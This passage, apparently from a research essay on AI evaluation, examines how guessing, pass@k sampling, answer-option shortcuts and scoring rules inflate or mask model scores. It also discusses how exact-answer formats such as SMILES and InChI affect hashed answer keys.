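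The mineral question is probably of a type where a list helps. An article about benitoite gives the name first and then the description, but the question gives the description and the model must supply the name. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that models have trouble with such reversals. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 could directly produce the answer to 82.9% of questions asked in the original direction and 74% of reversed ones. When models could choose from a few printed options, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. A list of minerals gives a model the same kind of help, but with thousands of options.

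The other form needs no list. The guesser asks the model the same question many times, with the model set to vary its replies, and tries the names that come up, starting with the most frequent. This can be done in an ordinary chat window, and it works for answers nobody has catalogued. However, the guesser can't try a name the model never writes.

### Estimating success within k replies

The success rate of this second method is pass@*k*. Drawing exactly 100 replies to measure pass@100 would be wasteful, because each question would yield a single yes or no. Evaluators instead draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct replies, and work out how often a random selection of *k* of them would include a correct one:

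pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* wrong ones, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* are wrong. The evaluator averages the result over all questions.

Suppose a model answers ten mineral questions 200 times each. It gets one question right 150 times, five questions right 4 times each, and the other four never. Its pass@1 is the average of its success rates on the ten questions (one at 75%, five at 2% and four at 0%), which is 8.5%, a score most people would consider failing.

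With 100 tries the picture changes. The first question is certain, because only 50 of its 200 replies are wrong and any selection of 100 must include a right one. For each of the five questions with 4 correct replies, the chance of missing all of them is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 6.1%

so the model succeeds 93.9% of the time. The last four questions stay at zero. Averaged over the test, pass@100 is 57%, and pass@10 is 19%. Putting the observed 2% into the formula for independent guesses would have given 87% instead of 93.9%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

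The *k* in this formula is the number of replies, but an attacker's guess budget is the number of hashes they can compute. If a model's 100 replies contain only a dozen different names, the attacker needs to hash each of those names only once. Pass@100 can therefore correspond to a guess budget much smaller than 100.

### How far down the right answer lies

Gekhman and colleagues come close to measuring this directly. They took about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these questions have one correct answer that is hard to guess. They put each question to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, recorded each model's most natural reply, and then sampled 1,000 more. Another language model graded the replies. The table shows the average share of questions answered correctly under different ways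 of picking one reply.

| Reply chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One of the 1,000 at random | 13.3% |
| The model's most natural reply | 21.2% |
| The most frequent of the 1,000 | 22.0% |
| The one the model rates most probable | 22.3% |
| A correct one, if any of the 1,000 is correct | 44.3% |

The last row assumes a perfect checker. A published hash gives an attacker something close to that, which doubles the number of correct answers they could get from these models. Without a checker, drawing 1,000 samples helps little, since the best simple way to choose among them gains about one point over asking once.

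But on 56% of the questions, all 1,000 replies were wrong. If each reply had had a 13.3% chance of being right on every question, thirty replies would have included the right answer to nearly all of them. The right answer ranked first among the models' replies for about a fifth of the questions and lower for a little under a quarter. More replies seemed unlikely to change this. For book authors, the last 200 replies from one model raised the share of its total probability covered by the sampled answers by only 0.003.

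One of their examples illustrates the middle group. The question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. The model would nearly always get this question wrong if asked once, but 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of including "Volvo", and a guesser working down the ranked list would reach it on the second try. The official answer was "Volvo Buses", which the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts. The grader accepted "Volvo", but a hash of "Volvo Buses" would not have matched it.

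A model may hold information about an answer that never appears in its samples. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a question and a proposed answer. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the official answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. An attacker with the weights and a list of minerals could in principle use such a classifier to rank the list and find answers that sampling would never produce.

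These are small models from 2024, and larger ones store far more. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not reliably answer questions about 26–34% of them straight away. When the models could reason before answering, the share fell to 11–12%. For common facts, current models therefore more often fail to recall a stored answer than lack one, and repeated questioning can help them recall it.

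Reasoning also lets a model do part of its guessing within a single reply. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) drew up to 100 replies per question from Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model and test, often by more at high *k*, and in one case nearly doubled it. The questions were simple and needed no chain of deductions. While reasoning, the models mostly wrote related facts, search plans and lists of candidate answers. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and answered correctly.

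A person who half-remembered a dynasty would do much the same. A model's one scored reply may therefore already come from a search through a list of candidates, though without a hash the model still has to choose among them by its own judgement.

### Right answers from unfinished reasoning

A model can sometimes find the right answer to a hard mathematics problem without solving it properly, even though there is no list of possible answers to download.

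Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read the full reasoning from 29 attempts at FrontierMath problems by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. Thirteen attempts ended in the correct answer. In a substantial minority of those 13, the model skipped part of the intended reasoning and in effect guessed. In one case, it noticed a pattern, formed a correct conjecture and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove it.

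The problems were meant to be guess-proof, and they do resist blind guessing. But the answers are numbers or formulas that a computer checks without requiring a proof. A mathematician with very high but still partial expertise can spot the right pattern and narrow an endless answer space to a single candidate. Thirteen successes are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Epoch AI's readers judged most of them to be proper solutions.

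Competition problems have a much smaller answer space. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. Researchers have nevertheless run pass@*k* on AIME problems with up to 1,024 tries. In one such comparison, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a model without special training in reasoning appeared to catch up with a trained version of itself when given enough tries. When the researchers counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, the trained version stayed ahead at every number of tries.

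Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found a way to spot guesses without judging the reasoning. They cut off a model's written solution at different points, had the model finish it 128 times from each point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. If the solution is making progress, the success rate should rise as the cutoff moves later. If the rate stays near zero until just before the final answer, the model has most likely guessed. In one such solution, a small model wrote that nothing in its work supported its answer.

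On 2024 AIME problems that the models solved only some of the time, this pattern appeared in 20% of the correct solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the older models, and 14% of those by the 7-billion-parameter version. It appeared in 0% of correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model trained to reason. On the 2025 problems, pass@*k* for the two older models dropped noticeably when the researchers removed the suspected guesses.

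Another measure also seems to suggest that newer models have stopped guessing. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, compared ordinary pass@*k* with a stricter version in which a second model must also approve the reasoning. The two differed by 19.7 points on average for an older generation of models, but by only 4.1 for a current one.

But the models judging the solutions were poor at detecting faulty reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, so that the steps around it no longer made sense. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the damaged ones. For two of the judges, acceptance fell sharply only when the final answer was wrong. The smaller gap doesn't establish that newer models reason soundly, since the judges would have missed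 many of the faults. The result for Qwen3-32B is better evidence because it needs no judge, but it comes from one model and 30 problems.

### Whether success after many tries counts as knowledge

According to Bricman, a model that can break a hashmark within a hundred samples arguably had some of the knowledge already.

Researchers who use pass@*k* often reason the same way. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, draws eight replies per question and takes one success as evidence that the model can produce a correct line of reasoning. That inference seems fair for most problems with eight tries, but it plainly isn't for an AIME problem with 1,024 tries.

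Some of the evidence supports Bricman. Calderon and colleagues tested whether reasoning helped models produce facts that they had failed to produce directly. In models built for reasoning, reasoning produced 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored and only 5–20% of those it had not.

The small models in *Inside-Out* fit his account less well. They wrote a correct answer at least once for 44.3% of the questions, but when Gekhman and colleagues let their classifier choose among the 1,000 replies to each question, it picked a correct one for only 23.7%. For the remaining fifth or so of the questions, the model wrote a correct answer, but the researchers found no signal in the model that favoured it. They suggest that these answers may be guesses, though the share of guesses is uncertain because a better classifier might have recognised some of them. Still, a model can evidently write the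 right answer without knowing it, and the reverse also seems to happen, since for 9% of the questions the model seemed to recognise an answer that it never wrote.

Bricman acknowledges that a program that blindly tries every string of characters will also find the answer eventually. He therefore treats knowledge as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it by how much a search narrows down the answers per unit of computation.

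He gives no formula, but a natural one follows from the bits in the mineral table. If a guesser ranks *N* candidates and puts the right answer in place *r*, the ranking is worth log₂(*N*/*r*) bits. A student who ranks benitoite fourth among 6,226 minerals has 10.6 of the 12.6 bits needed to name it outright, and one who ranks it halfway down has one bit. A lucky guesser can score well on a single question, so the measure is reliable only as an average over many questions.

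Dividing by computation can give misleading results, however. Hashing all 6,226 names with an ordinary function takes a laptop a fraction of a second, far less computation than generating 1,000 replies with a large language model. By Bricman's standard, taken literally, the beginner who hashes the whole list would know more mineralogy than the model. The standard works better if it divides by the number of guesses instead, or if each hash is so slow that checking guesses takes up most of the computation.

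Other definitions give the same student very different marks. Gekhman and colleagues score knowledge of a fact by the share of wrong answers that rank below the right one. With benitoite in fourth place, 6,222 of the 6,225 wrong names rank below it, so the student scores 99.95%. Their stricter score is one if the right answer ranks above every wrong one and zero otherwise, so the student gets zero. Calderon and colleagues require a correct reply more than half the time to each of four versions of a question, two in each direction. A student who names benitoite a quarter of the time would fail this test too.

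These definitions are all valid, but they serve different purposes. Calderon and colleagues' definition suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can be relied on for a fact, because a model is unlikely to guess correctly on all four versions of the question. It is a poor guide to what an attacker could extract. An attacker with a published hash to check against can recover the student's missing two bits in at most four guesses, and it makes no difference to the attacker whether the other 10.6 bits came from a mineralogy course, a database or luck.

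## Answer formats and scoring rules that limit guessing

In a supervised test, a guesser can give only one answer per question. The evaluator can change the answer format to make a guess less likely to be correct, and change the scoring rule so that guessing earns fewer points on average.

With *m* printed options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/*m*, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. Adding options reduces lucky answers only if guessers might choose them. Suppose the question about the blue silicate offers benitoite, fresnoite, calcite and halite. A student who remembers that calcite is a carbonate and halite is rock salt has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Adding gypsum and pyrite would cut 1/*m* from 25% to 17% but might not change the student's chance.

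In a paper on medical exams, *Adding to the debate on the numbers of options for MCQs*, Tweed (2019) likewise describes many studies in which cutting the options from five to three or four made the questions no worse. He still argues for longer lists, but mainly because doctors rarely face exactly five choices in practice.

In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) added city names as wrong answers to WMDP-bio, the biology part of the test that Li and colleagues published. Five models lost 9–13% of their original scores when the number of options grew from four to ten, and 11–17% when it grew to 26. But a sensible guesser can rule out the cities without knowing any biology, and so still has a one in four chance. The extra options probably distracted the models, in which case the lower scores are not evidence of less guessing.

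### Options that give the answer away

Test-takers can sometimes pick the right option without reading the question, which is called a choices-only shortcut. To measure how well a model could score using these shortcuts, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. The last column below gives the number of options per question at which blind guessing would get the same score.

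| Test | Options | Blind guess | Options alone | Equivalent number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 2.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |

MMLU is a widely used test covering 57 subjects, and many of its questions come from real exams. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options. The six extra options should have made guessing much harder, but the trained model did slightly better with them than without. (The two tests don't contain exactly the same questions, so the comparison is a little rough.)

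MMLU-Pro used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write the additional wrong options. If those options share patterns of length or wording, a classifier can learn to recognise and discard them without using subject knowledge. A classifier that discarded all six would choose among the original four, where it could expect to score about 39%. The measured 41% fits this explanation, though it could be a coincidence.

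Different authorship can't be the whole explanation, however. In an imitation of MMLU, a model wrote the questions and both the right and wrong answers, yet the options alone were enough to score 61%. Perhaps right answers tend to be longer and more carefully qualified than invented ones because they have to be accurate. SuperGPQA, in the table above, is a machine-assisted expansion of GPQA, whose human writers took explicit measures against shortcuts.

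Revising a test does not always prevent guessing. Other researchers found that picking the odd one out often worked on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, so its makers released a version with only one wrong option per question. Without seeing the questions, Chandak and colleagues scored 83% on that version, where blind guessing gives 50%. They also scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up selection from an older test called HellaSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

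These figures measure what a model could exploit after being trained to do so. The same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers just showed it the options and asked for an answer. A model may also not use a shortcut when it can read the question. But options seem to inflate scores in ordinary use. On hard mathematics problems, multiple-choice results agreed poorly with whether a model could produce the answer without the options, and 85% of the disagreements came from the model picking the right option for a problem it got wrong without them. The researchers therefore recommend removing the options and having a second model compare the free-form answer with a reference answer.

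Some success without seeing the question is also legitimate, because it draws on relevant knowledge. If the options are benitoite, quartz, calcite and gypsum, a guesser might pick benitoite because the others are all common, which takes no relevant knowledge. If the options are benitoite, fresnoite, bazirite and pabstite, someone who knows some mineralogy may recognise four barium silicates, work out that the question concerns their other ingredients or their colour, and go on to answer it properly.

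Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two cases in *BenchMarker*. They show three strong models only the answer options and ask each to choose an answer and guess the original question. If the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one, their tool flags a shortcut. The best automatic judge of whether the questions matched agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a judge that never flags anything. The tool is therefore useful for auditing a whole test, but not reliable enough to justify rejecting a single question.

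Balepur and colleagues also found that the machine-written options in MMLU-Pro introduced new faults, including implausible wrong answers and questions with more than one right answer. A model can choose a right answer to one of the latter and still be marked wrong, so part of the apparent difficulty of MMLU-Pro may come from flawed questions.

### Removing shortcuts from a biology test

Shortcuts are a particular problem when researchers want to show that a model does not know something. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They planned to check the models' ignorance with WMDP-bio, but found that always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%.

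Three other models received the answer options without the questions and scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about 180. The overlap suggests that the options for some questions contain cues that all three models pick up. Memorisation of the published test is a less likely cause, because the highest-scoring model's reported training cutoff was three months before WMDP came out.

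O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868. They also made a second version that doesn't show the model the options. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's reply. Blind guessing still scores 25%, but the model can't compare the options. This version has 1,076 of the original 1,273 questions, because the other 197 make sense only with the options in view, like those that include "all of the above".

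| Model | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered text | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% |
| Trained on strongly filtered text | 40% | 49% | 35% | about 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 89% | 65% | 46% |

The filtered model does no better than chance when the options are hidden, although it appears to have kept a fair amount of biology knowledge on the full test. Most of that apparent knowledge therefore probably came from the multiple-choice format. One of the attacks the researchers used to recover the missing knowledge raised multiple-choice scores but not scores with hidden options. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

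The 868 remaining questions still allow shortcuts, since two of the three models may have guessed the answer to any of them. The filter also discards questions whose topic a knowledgeable model could infer from the options, so some of the drop in scores may come from losing questions on well-known material. The version with hidden options is more convincing, but it also leaves out a particular kind of question.

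### Very long lists

In a long-menu question, the student types a few letters into an empty box, and the computer shows matching entries from a hidden list for the student to choose from. The list may be as long as the International Classification of Diseases. A computer can still mark the answers because every entry has a fixed spelling.

In *Comparison of long-menu and single-best-answer multiple choice questions* (2019), Cerutti, Stollar and colleagues tested long-menu questions in real medical exams at the University of Geneva. They put 88 questions into 22 exams. For each question, they randomly gave about half the students a short list, usually of five options, and the other half a long menu. Students scored 77.80% with short lists and 71.45% with long menus.

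Blind guessing would produce a gap of about that size. If students either knew the answer or picked at random from five options, a score of 77.80% would mean they knew 72.25% of the answers and guessed 5.55% correctly. The long-menu score was within a percentage point of 72.25%. However, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 points, and students with partial knowledge could have produced similar totals, so this doesn't establish that the students guessed blindly.

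The short lists did not include 54.4% of the wrong answers that students chose from the long menus, so the examiners had failed to anticipate more than half of the mistakes students made. A student who makes one of those mistakes on a short list finds the answer missing, realises something is wrong, and can try again.

Long menus seem to remove some lucky answers without ranking students more accurately. Examiners measure how well a question separates strong students from weak ones by correlating success on that question with the score on the whole exam. In the trial, this correlation averaged 0.22 for long menus and 0.21 for short lists. Cerutti, Blondon and Galetto's earlier *Long-menu questions in computer-based assessments* (2016) found a larger advantage for long menus, 0.30 to 0.22, and also found long-menu questions easier. But it analysed old paediatrics exams in which each format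 had its own questions, so the long-menu questions may have been better questions. The trial is better evidence because it kept the wording identical.

Extended matching questions are a compromise in which several questions share a printed list of 9 to 26 options. *Multiple choice questions are superior to extended matching questions* (Eijsvogels, van den Brand and Hopman, 2013) compared exams taken by first-year students at a Dutch university. On the extended matching exam, 8% failed and half got top marks, compared with 21% and a third on the ordinary multiple choice exam. The researchers concluded that multiple choice is better at identifying weak students and extended matching is better at identifying excellent ones.

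That conclusion looks doubtful because the two exams covered different courses and only the multiple-choice exam deducted marks for wrong answers, a difference that Eijsvogels and colleagues suggest as an explanation. The results may show little more than that one exam was easier to pass. But they show that a longer list doesn't guarantee lower marks if the scoring rule changes at the same time.

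If students chose from a menu of all the mineral names, nearly every blind guess would be wrong, but a student who had narrowed the answer to five names would still guess correctly 20% of the time, however long the menu was.

### Questions that need several right answers at once

A test maker can require several correct judgements for one mark instead of lengthening the list of options. A question might make five statements about benitoite and ask which are true. If each statement can be true or false independently of the others, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, and a blind guesser gets the mark about 3% of the time. With ten statements, the chance is 1 in 1,024. Revealing how many statements are true makes guessing easier. If the question says that two of the five are true, there are only ten possible answers.

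The *Virology Capabilities Test* gives credit only when the model judges every statement in a question correctly. This makes GPT-5.5's score of 52% in April 2026 more impressive than 52% on a four-option test. If every question had five statements, a model guessing blindly would score about 3%.

Requiring all five statements to be judged correctly also lowers the scores of people who know a lot. An expert who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right on only 59% of questions. A score of 52% would correspond to about 88% accuracy on single statements. So a person or model with a low score on such a test may still know a lot, and neither human nor model scores are comparable with those from ordinary multiple choice.

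Someone with partial expertise still has an advantage. A student who is sure about three of the five statements has only four possible replies left, so a guess succeeds 25% of the time. The wording can also still give away answers, for instance if the true statements tend to be longer. Chandak and colleagues tried a related method, which they credit to the makers of the virology test, in which a model judges each option without seeing the others. On the mathematics problems, this measured the model's ability more accurately than ordinary multiple choice, but much less accurately than comparing free replies with a reference answer.

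Pairing existing questions has the same effect. Ivanov and Volkov paired WMDP-bio questions and asked models to answer both together. Two questions with four options each have 16 possible answer combinations, so blind guessing gets a pair right 6.25% of the time. Picking the longest option, which works on 46% of single questions, would still work on about 21% of pairs (0.46 × 0.46). Pairing therefore lowers the success rate of shortcuts but leaves it well above chance.

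The eight models tested also became less accurate on the individual questions within a pair, by between 1.2% and 31.6% of their original scores. Guessing can't explain this drop, because a model that guesses at one question in a pair has the same four options as before. Training two of the models on paired chemistry questions reduced the drop from 31.6% to 23.7% for one and from 8.5% to 5.3% for the other, so unfamiliarity with the format caused at least part of it. All eight models are from 2024 or earlier, and Ivanov and Volkov expected models trained to reason to handle the format better. Evaluators who pair questions should check that a lower score doesn't just reflect difficulty with the instructions.

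### Taking marks off for wrong answers

The classic correction for guessing leaves the question alone and subtracts an estimate of the lucky answers. A blind guesser facing *m* options gives, on average, *m* − 1 wrong answers for every right one. So if someone gives *W* wrong answers, they probably also guessed *W*/(*m* − 1) correctly, and their corrected score is

*R* − *W*/(*m* − 1)

where *R* is the number of right answers. On 100 questions with four options, a blind guesser can expect 25 right and 75 wrong, and 25 − 75/3 is zero.

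The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea. On 100 questions, a student who can always rule out two of the four options, but never more, expects 50 right and 50 wrong, for a corrected score of 33. That is the score expected of someone who knew a third of the answers, but this student knew none. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, report this as the main criticism of the two-option version of the formula, *R* − *W*, which dates from 1920. They add that if everyone answers every question, the correction doesn't change the ranking.

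The correction is less accurate when a model uses shortcuts. The model that scored 41% on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions would still score 34% after correction, because the formula assumes it was equally likely to guess any of the ten options. On MMLU, its corrected score would be 19%. An evaluator could get a more realistic baseline by replacing 1/*m* with a model's score when it sees only the options.

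The scoring rule can affect a student's score more than the student's knowledge does. Kanzow and colleagues found 21 scoring rules in the literature and calculated what someone who knows half the answers would score under each. On questions with five options, the scores ranged from −60% to 92%. The most generous rule gives 0.8 points for a wrong answer. They recommend giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, with a pass mark that allows for guessing.

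Elimination scoring tries to measure partial knowledge directly. Students cross out the options they believe are wrong, and the examiner gives marks according to how many they have correctly removed. In the version that Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018) tested in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, a student who removes *x* wrong options out of *m*, and keeps the right one, earns

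*x* / ((*m* − *x*)(*m* − 1))

Anyone who crosses out the right answer loses 1/(*m* − 1). With five options this gives the following marks.

| Options left, including the right one | Mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/16 |
| 5 (nothing crossed out) | 0 |

Under this scoring rule, students gain nothing on average by guessing. A student who is unsure between two options can keep both and earn 3/8. Picking one at random earns 1 half the time and loses 1/4 the other half, which also averages 3/8.

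Vanderoost and colleagues compared this rule with the ordinary penalty for wrong answers in two courses taken by 683 medical students in Belgium. After adjusting for the students' ability, they found no significant difference in average scores. In each exam that used elimination, over 95% of students left several options open on at least one question, and on average they did so for 15–19% of the questions. Fewer students left questions blank than under the ordinary penalty. The researchers could not randomly assign students, but the two year groups swapped rules between courses and the results were consistent. Elimination scoring is particularly attractive for safety evaluators because it records how far a test-taker can narrow down the possible answers, which an attacker with a published hash would want to know.

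A third rule penalizes wrong answers more than "I don't know". Under ordinary scoring, a wrong answer loses no points, so an unsure model should guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular AI tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated fraction *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

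A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty, *t*/(1 − *t*), is 1 point for a threshold *t* of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The old correction for guessing sets *t* to 1/*m* for a question with *m* options, so it doesn't deter anyone who can rule out even one option from guessing. Kalai and colleagues' rule also works without printed options, where *m* has no obvious value.

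The rule depends on test-takers judging their own confidence well and acting on it, which students don't always do. Cautious students leave questions blank even when guessing would raise their expected score, so their scores partly reflect temperament. The rule can also hide dangerous knowledge. Kalai and colleagues want models to stop stating falsehoods confidently, and for that purpose a model that is 50% sure should say so. An evaluator worried about misuse needs to know that the model has a 50% chance of being right, but with a 75% threshold the model abstains and appears to know nothing.

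### Asking the same question again

An evaluator can also repeat a question in altered forms and give credit only if the model is right every time. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues tried this on 1,273 five-option medical questions in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025). For each question, they made 26 versions of the options by shuffling them, removing some or replacing a wrong answer with "none of the above". GPT-4o's score fell from 85% on the original questions to 73% when it had to answer every version correctly. The score of MedLlama3, a small medical model, fell from 74% to 18%.

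Blind guessing would almost never get all 26 versions right, so the 73% must come from something more stable. But a model that is right 98% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would pass all 26 for only 59% of questions, so the 18% does not mean that MedLlama3 guessed most of its other answers. Some of the altered forms may also have confused the smaller model.

A model can also answer consistently without knowing the answer. If it always picks the longest of five options, shuffling them doesn't change its choice. A student who is unsure whether the answer is benitoite or fresnoite, but always picks the more famous name, is equally consistent. Cavalin and colleagues' check is therefore good at detecting random choices but much weaker against shortcuts and partial expertise.

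### Which scores guessing can explain

The table gives the expected score for different guessers on a hypothetical test of 100 mineral questions, and the lowest score that each would reach less than 1% of the time. These figures hold if the questions are independent and a guesser who shortens the list never removes the right answer.

| Format | Guesser | Chance per question | Expected score | Reached less than 1% of the time |
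|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | Knows nothing | 25% | 25 | 36 |
| Four options | Uses a shortcut as good as the longest option in WMDP-bio | 46% | 46 | 59 |
| Four options | Always rules out two | 50% | 50 | 63 |
| Four true-or-false statements | Knows nothing | 6.25% | 6 | 13 |
| Four true-or-false statements | Is sure of two | 25% | 25 | 36 |
| Typed name | Knows nothing | 0.016% | 0 | 2 |
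| Typed name | Has narrowed it to five | 20% | 20 | 31 |

A score of 40 on the four-option test is far too high for blind guessing, but someone using the shortcut would usually score higher. When names must be typed, 40 is out of reach even for a guesser who has five candidates for every question. But a guesser who has narrowed each question to two equally likely names expects 50 in both formats, so removing the options does not protect against them.

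The scoring rule can sometimes help show which kind of test-taker produced a score. Suppose two people sit the four-option test, one who can always narrow the answer to two options but never to one, and another who knows 33 answers and has no idea about the other 67. If each uses a sensible strategy under every rule, their expected scores are as follows.

| Scoring rule | Always down to two | Knows 33 |
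|---|---|---|
| One point per right answer | 50 | 50 |
| Corrected for guessing | 33 | 33 |
| Elimination | 33 | 33 |
| "I don't know" allowed, 75% threshold | 0 | 33 |

The first two rules do not distinguish between these people. Elimination gives them the same total, but their answer sheets differ, since one has two options left on every question and the other has solved 33 questions and left 67 untouched. The 75% threshold separates them most clearly, but it is also the most misleading rule if the evaluator is worried about a published answer key, because the person who scores zero could recover all 100 answers from the hashes with at most two guesses each.

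## What makes an answer exact enough to check

When a question has no answer options to choose from, a grader has to decide whether each written reply is right. A computer can do this by comparing characters, but only if the question has one correct answer and everyone writes it the same way. The table lists six requirements for such a question. Each example illustrates only the requirement in its row and may fail the others.

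| Requirement | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only one answer is correct | Which blue silicate of barium and titanium glows under short-wave ultraviolet light? | Which silicate contains barium? |
| Nobody needs printed options to answer it | Which mineral is California's state gem? | Which of these minerals is a carbonate? |
| The answer does not change with time | How many mineral species did the International Mineralogical Association list in July 2026? | How many mineral species are there? |
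| The answer has a canonical form | What is the approved name of the mineral BaTiSi₃O₉? | What is the formula of benitoite? (Some write BaTi(Si₃O₉).) |
| Independent experts give the same answer | In which Californian county did prospectors first find benitoite? | Which mineral is the rarest? |
| Quick trials and standard values do not reveal it | In how many ways can a museum choose 15 minerals from a numbered list of 60 without taking two neighbours? | How hard is benitoite on the Mohs scale, which runs from 1 to 10? |

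The county question meets the first five requirements but fails the last, because California has only 58 counties.

Question writers can easily overlook a second correct answer when they make an assumption without noticing it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about exam physics, describes a question on metal fatigue that depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumed ten million. One million is equally standard, but a model that uses it is marked wrong however well it reasons. Stating the number in the question would have removed the ambiguity.

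Checking that an answer fits is also much easier than checking that no other answer does. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an answer is unique, but in most other fields the best evidence is a complete list of the alternatives, which is also the best tool for guessing. For the mineral question, both the question writer and a guesser can filter the official list by composition and colour to see which minerals remain.

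Many multiple-choice questions are too vague to use without their options, because the options show how specific the answer should be. When Chandak and colleagues converted MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions to free-response format, they kept only those that two people judged to be specific enough and to have a single correct answer, which removed more than half.

The makers of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and of BrowseComp asked their writers for questions with "single, indisputable, short answers that would not change over time". The 1,266 BrowseComp questions also had to be hard to solve but easy to verify, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), and the makers confirmed that several models of the time failed them. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, has much the same rules and requires public web evidence for every answer.

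Easy verification helps guessers as well as graders. Someone with five candidate minerals can look up each one and see which matches the description, even without a published hash. Publishing a hash therefore gives guessers little extra help when a question is built from public facts. It helps them more when no public source would settle the matter, which is presumably the case for the most sensitive questions.

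A long answer can still fail the last requirement. The answer to the museum question has twelve digits, so a blind guess has almost no chance of being right. But there are exactly as many ways to choose 15 minerals from 60 without neighbours as there are to choose any 15 from 46. A student who suspects that the rule about neighbours just shrinks the list, but doesn't know by how much, has only 45 list sizes to try, from 15 to 59. One guess in a supervised test would have a 2% chance of being right, and if a hash of the answer is published, the student can check all 45 candidates against it and be certain to find the answer.

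### One molecule, many strings

Bricman suggested SMILES strings as exact answers, but a molecule usually has several valid ones. Ethanol is a chain of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, with hydrogen atoms that SMILES normally leaves out. Starting from one end of the chain gives CCO, and starting from the other gives OCC. Starting in the middle gives C(C)O or C(O)C, where the brackets mark a branch. These four strings have different hashes, so if the answer key contains the hash of CCO, a chemist who writes OCC gets no credit.

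There are three common ways to settle on one form.

| Format | Ethanol | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical SMILES | CCO | Different programs may choose different strings for the same molecule |
| Standard InChI | InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3 | The reply may leave out a detail, such as which mirror image is meant |
| Systematic name | ethanol | Chemists also use older names, such as ethyl alcohol |

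A program writes a canonical SMILES string by numbering a molecule's atoms according to a fixed rule and listing them in the resulting order. The rule differs between programs, so a test maker has to name the program and preferably the version. InChI avoids most of this problem because it has one official algorithm, maintained for IUPAC, the international chemistry union. However, standard InChI deliberately gives the same string to some structures that differ only in the position of a hydrogen atom. If a question is about that difference, checking answers by standard InChI can mark the wrong structure correct.

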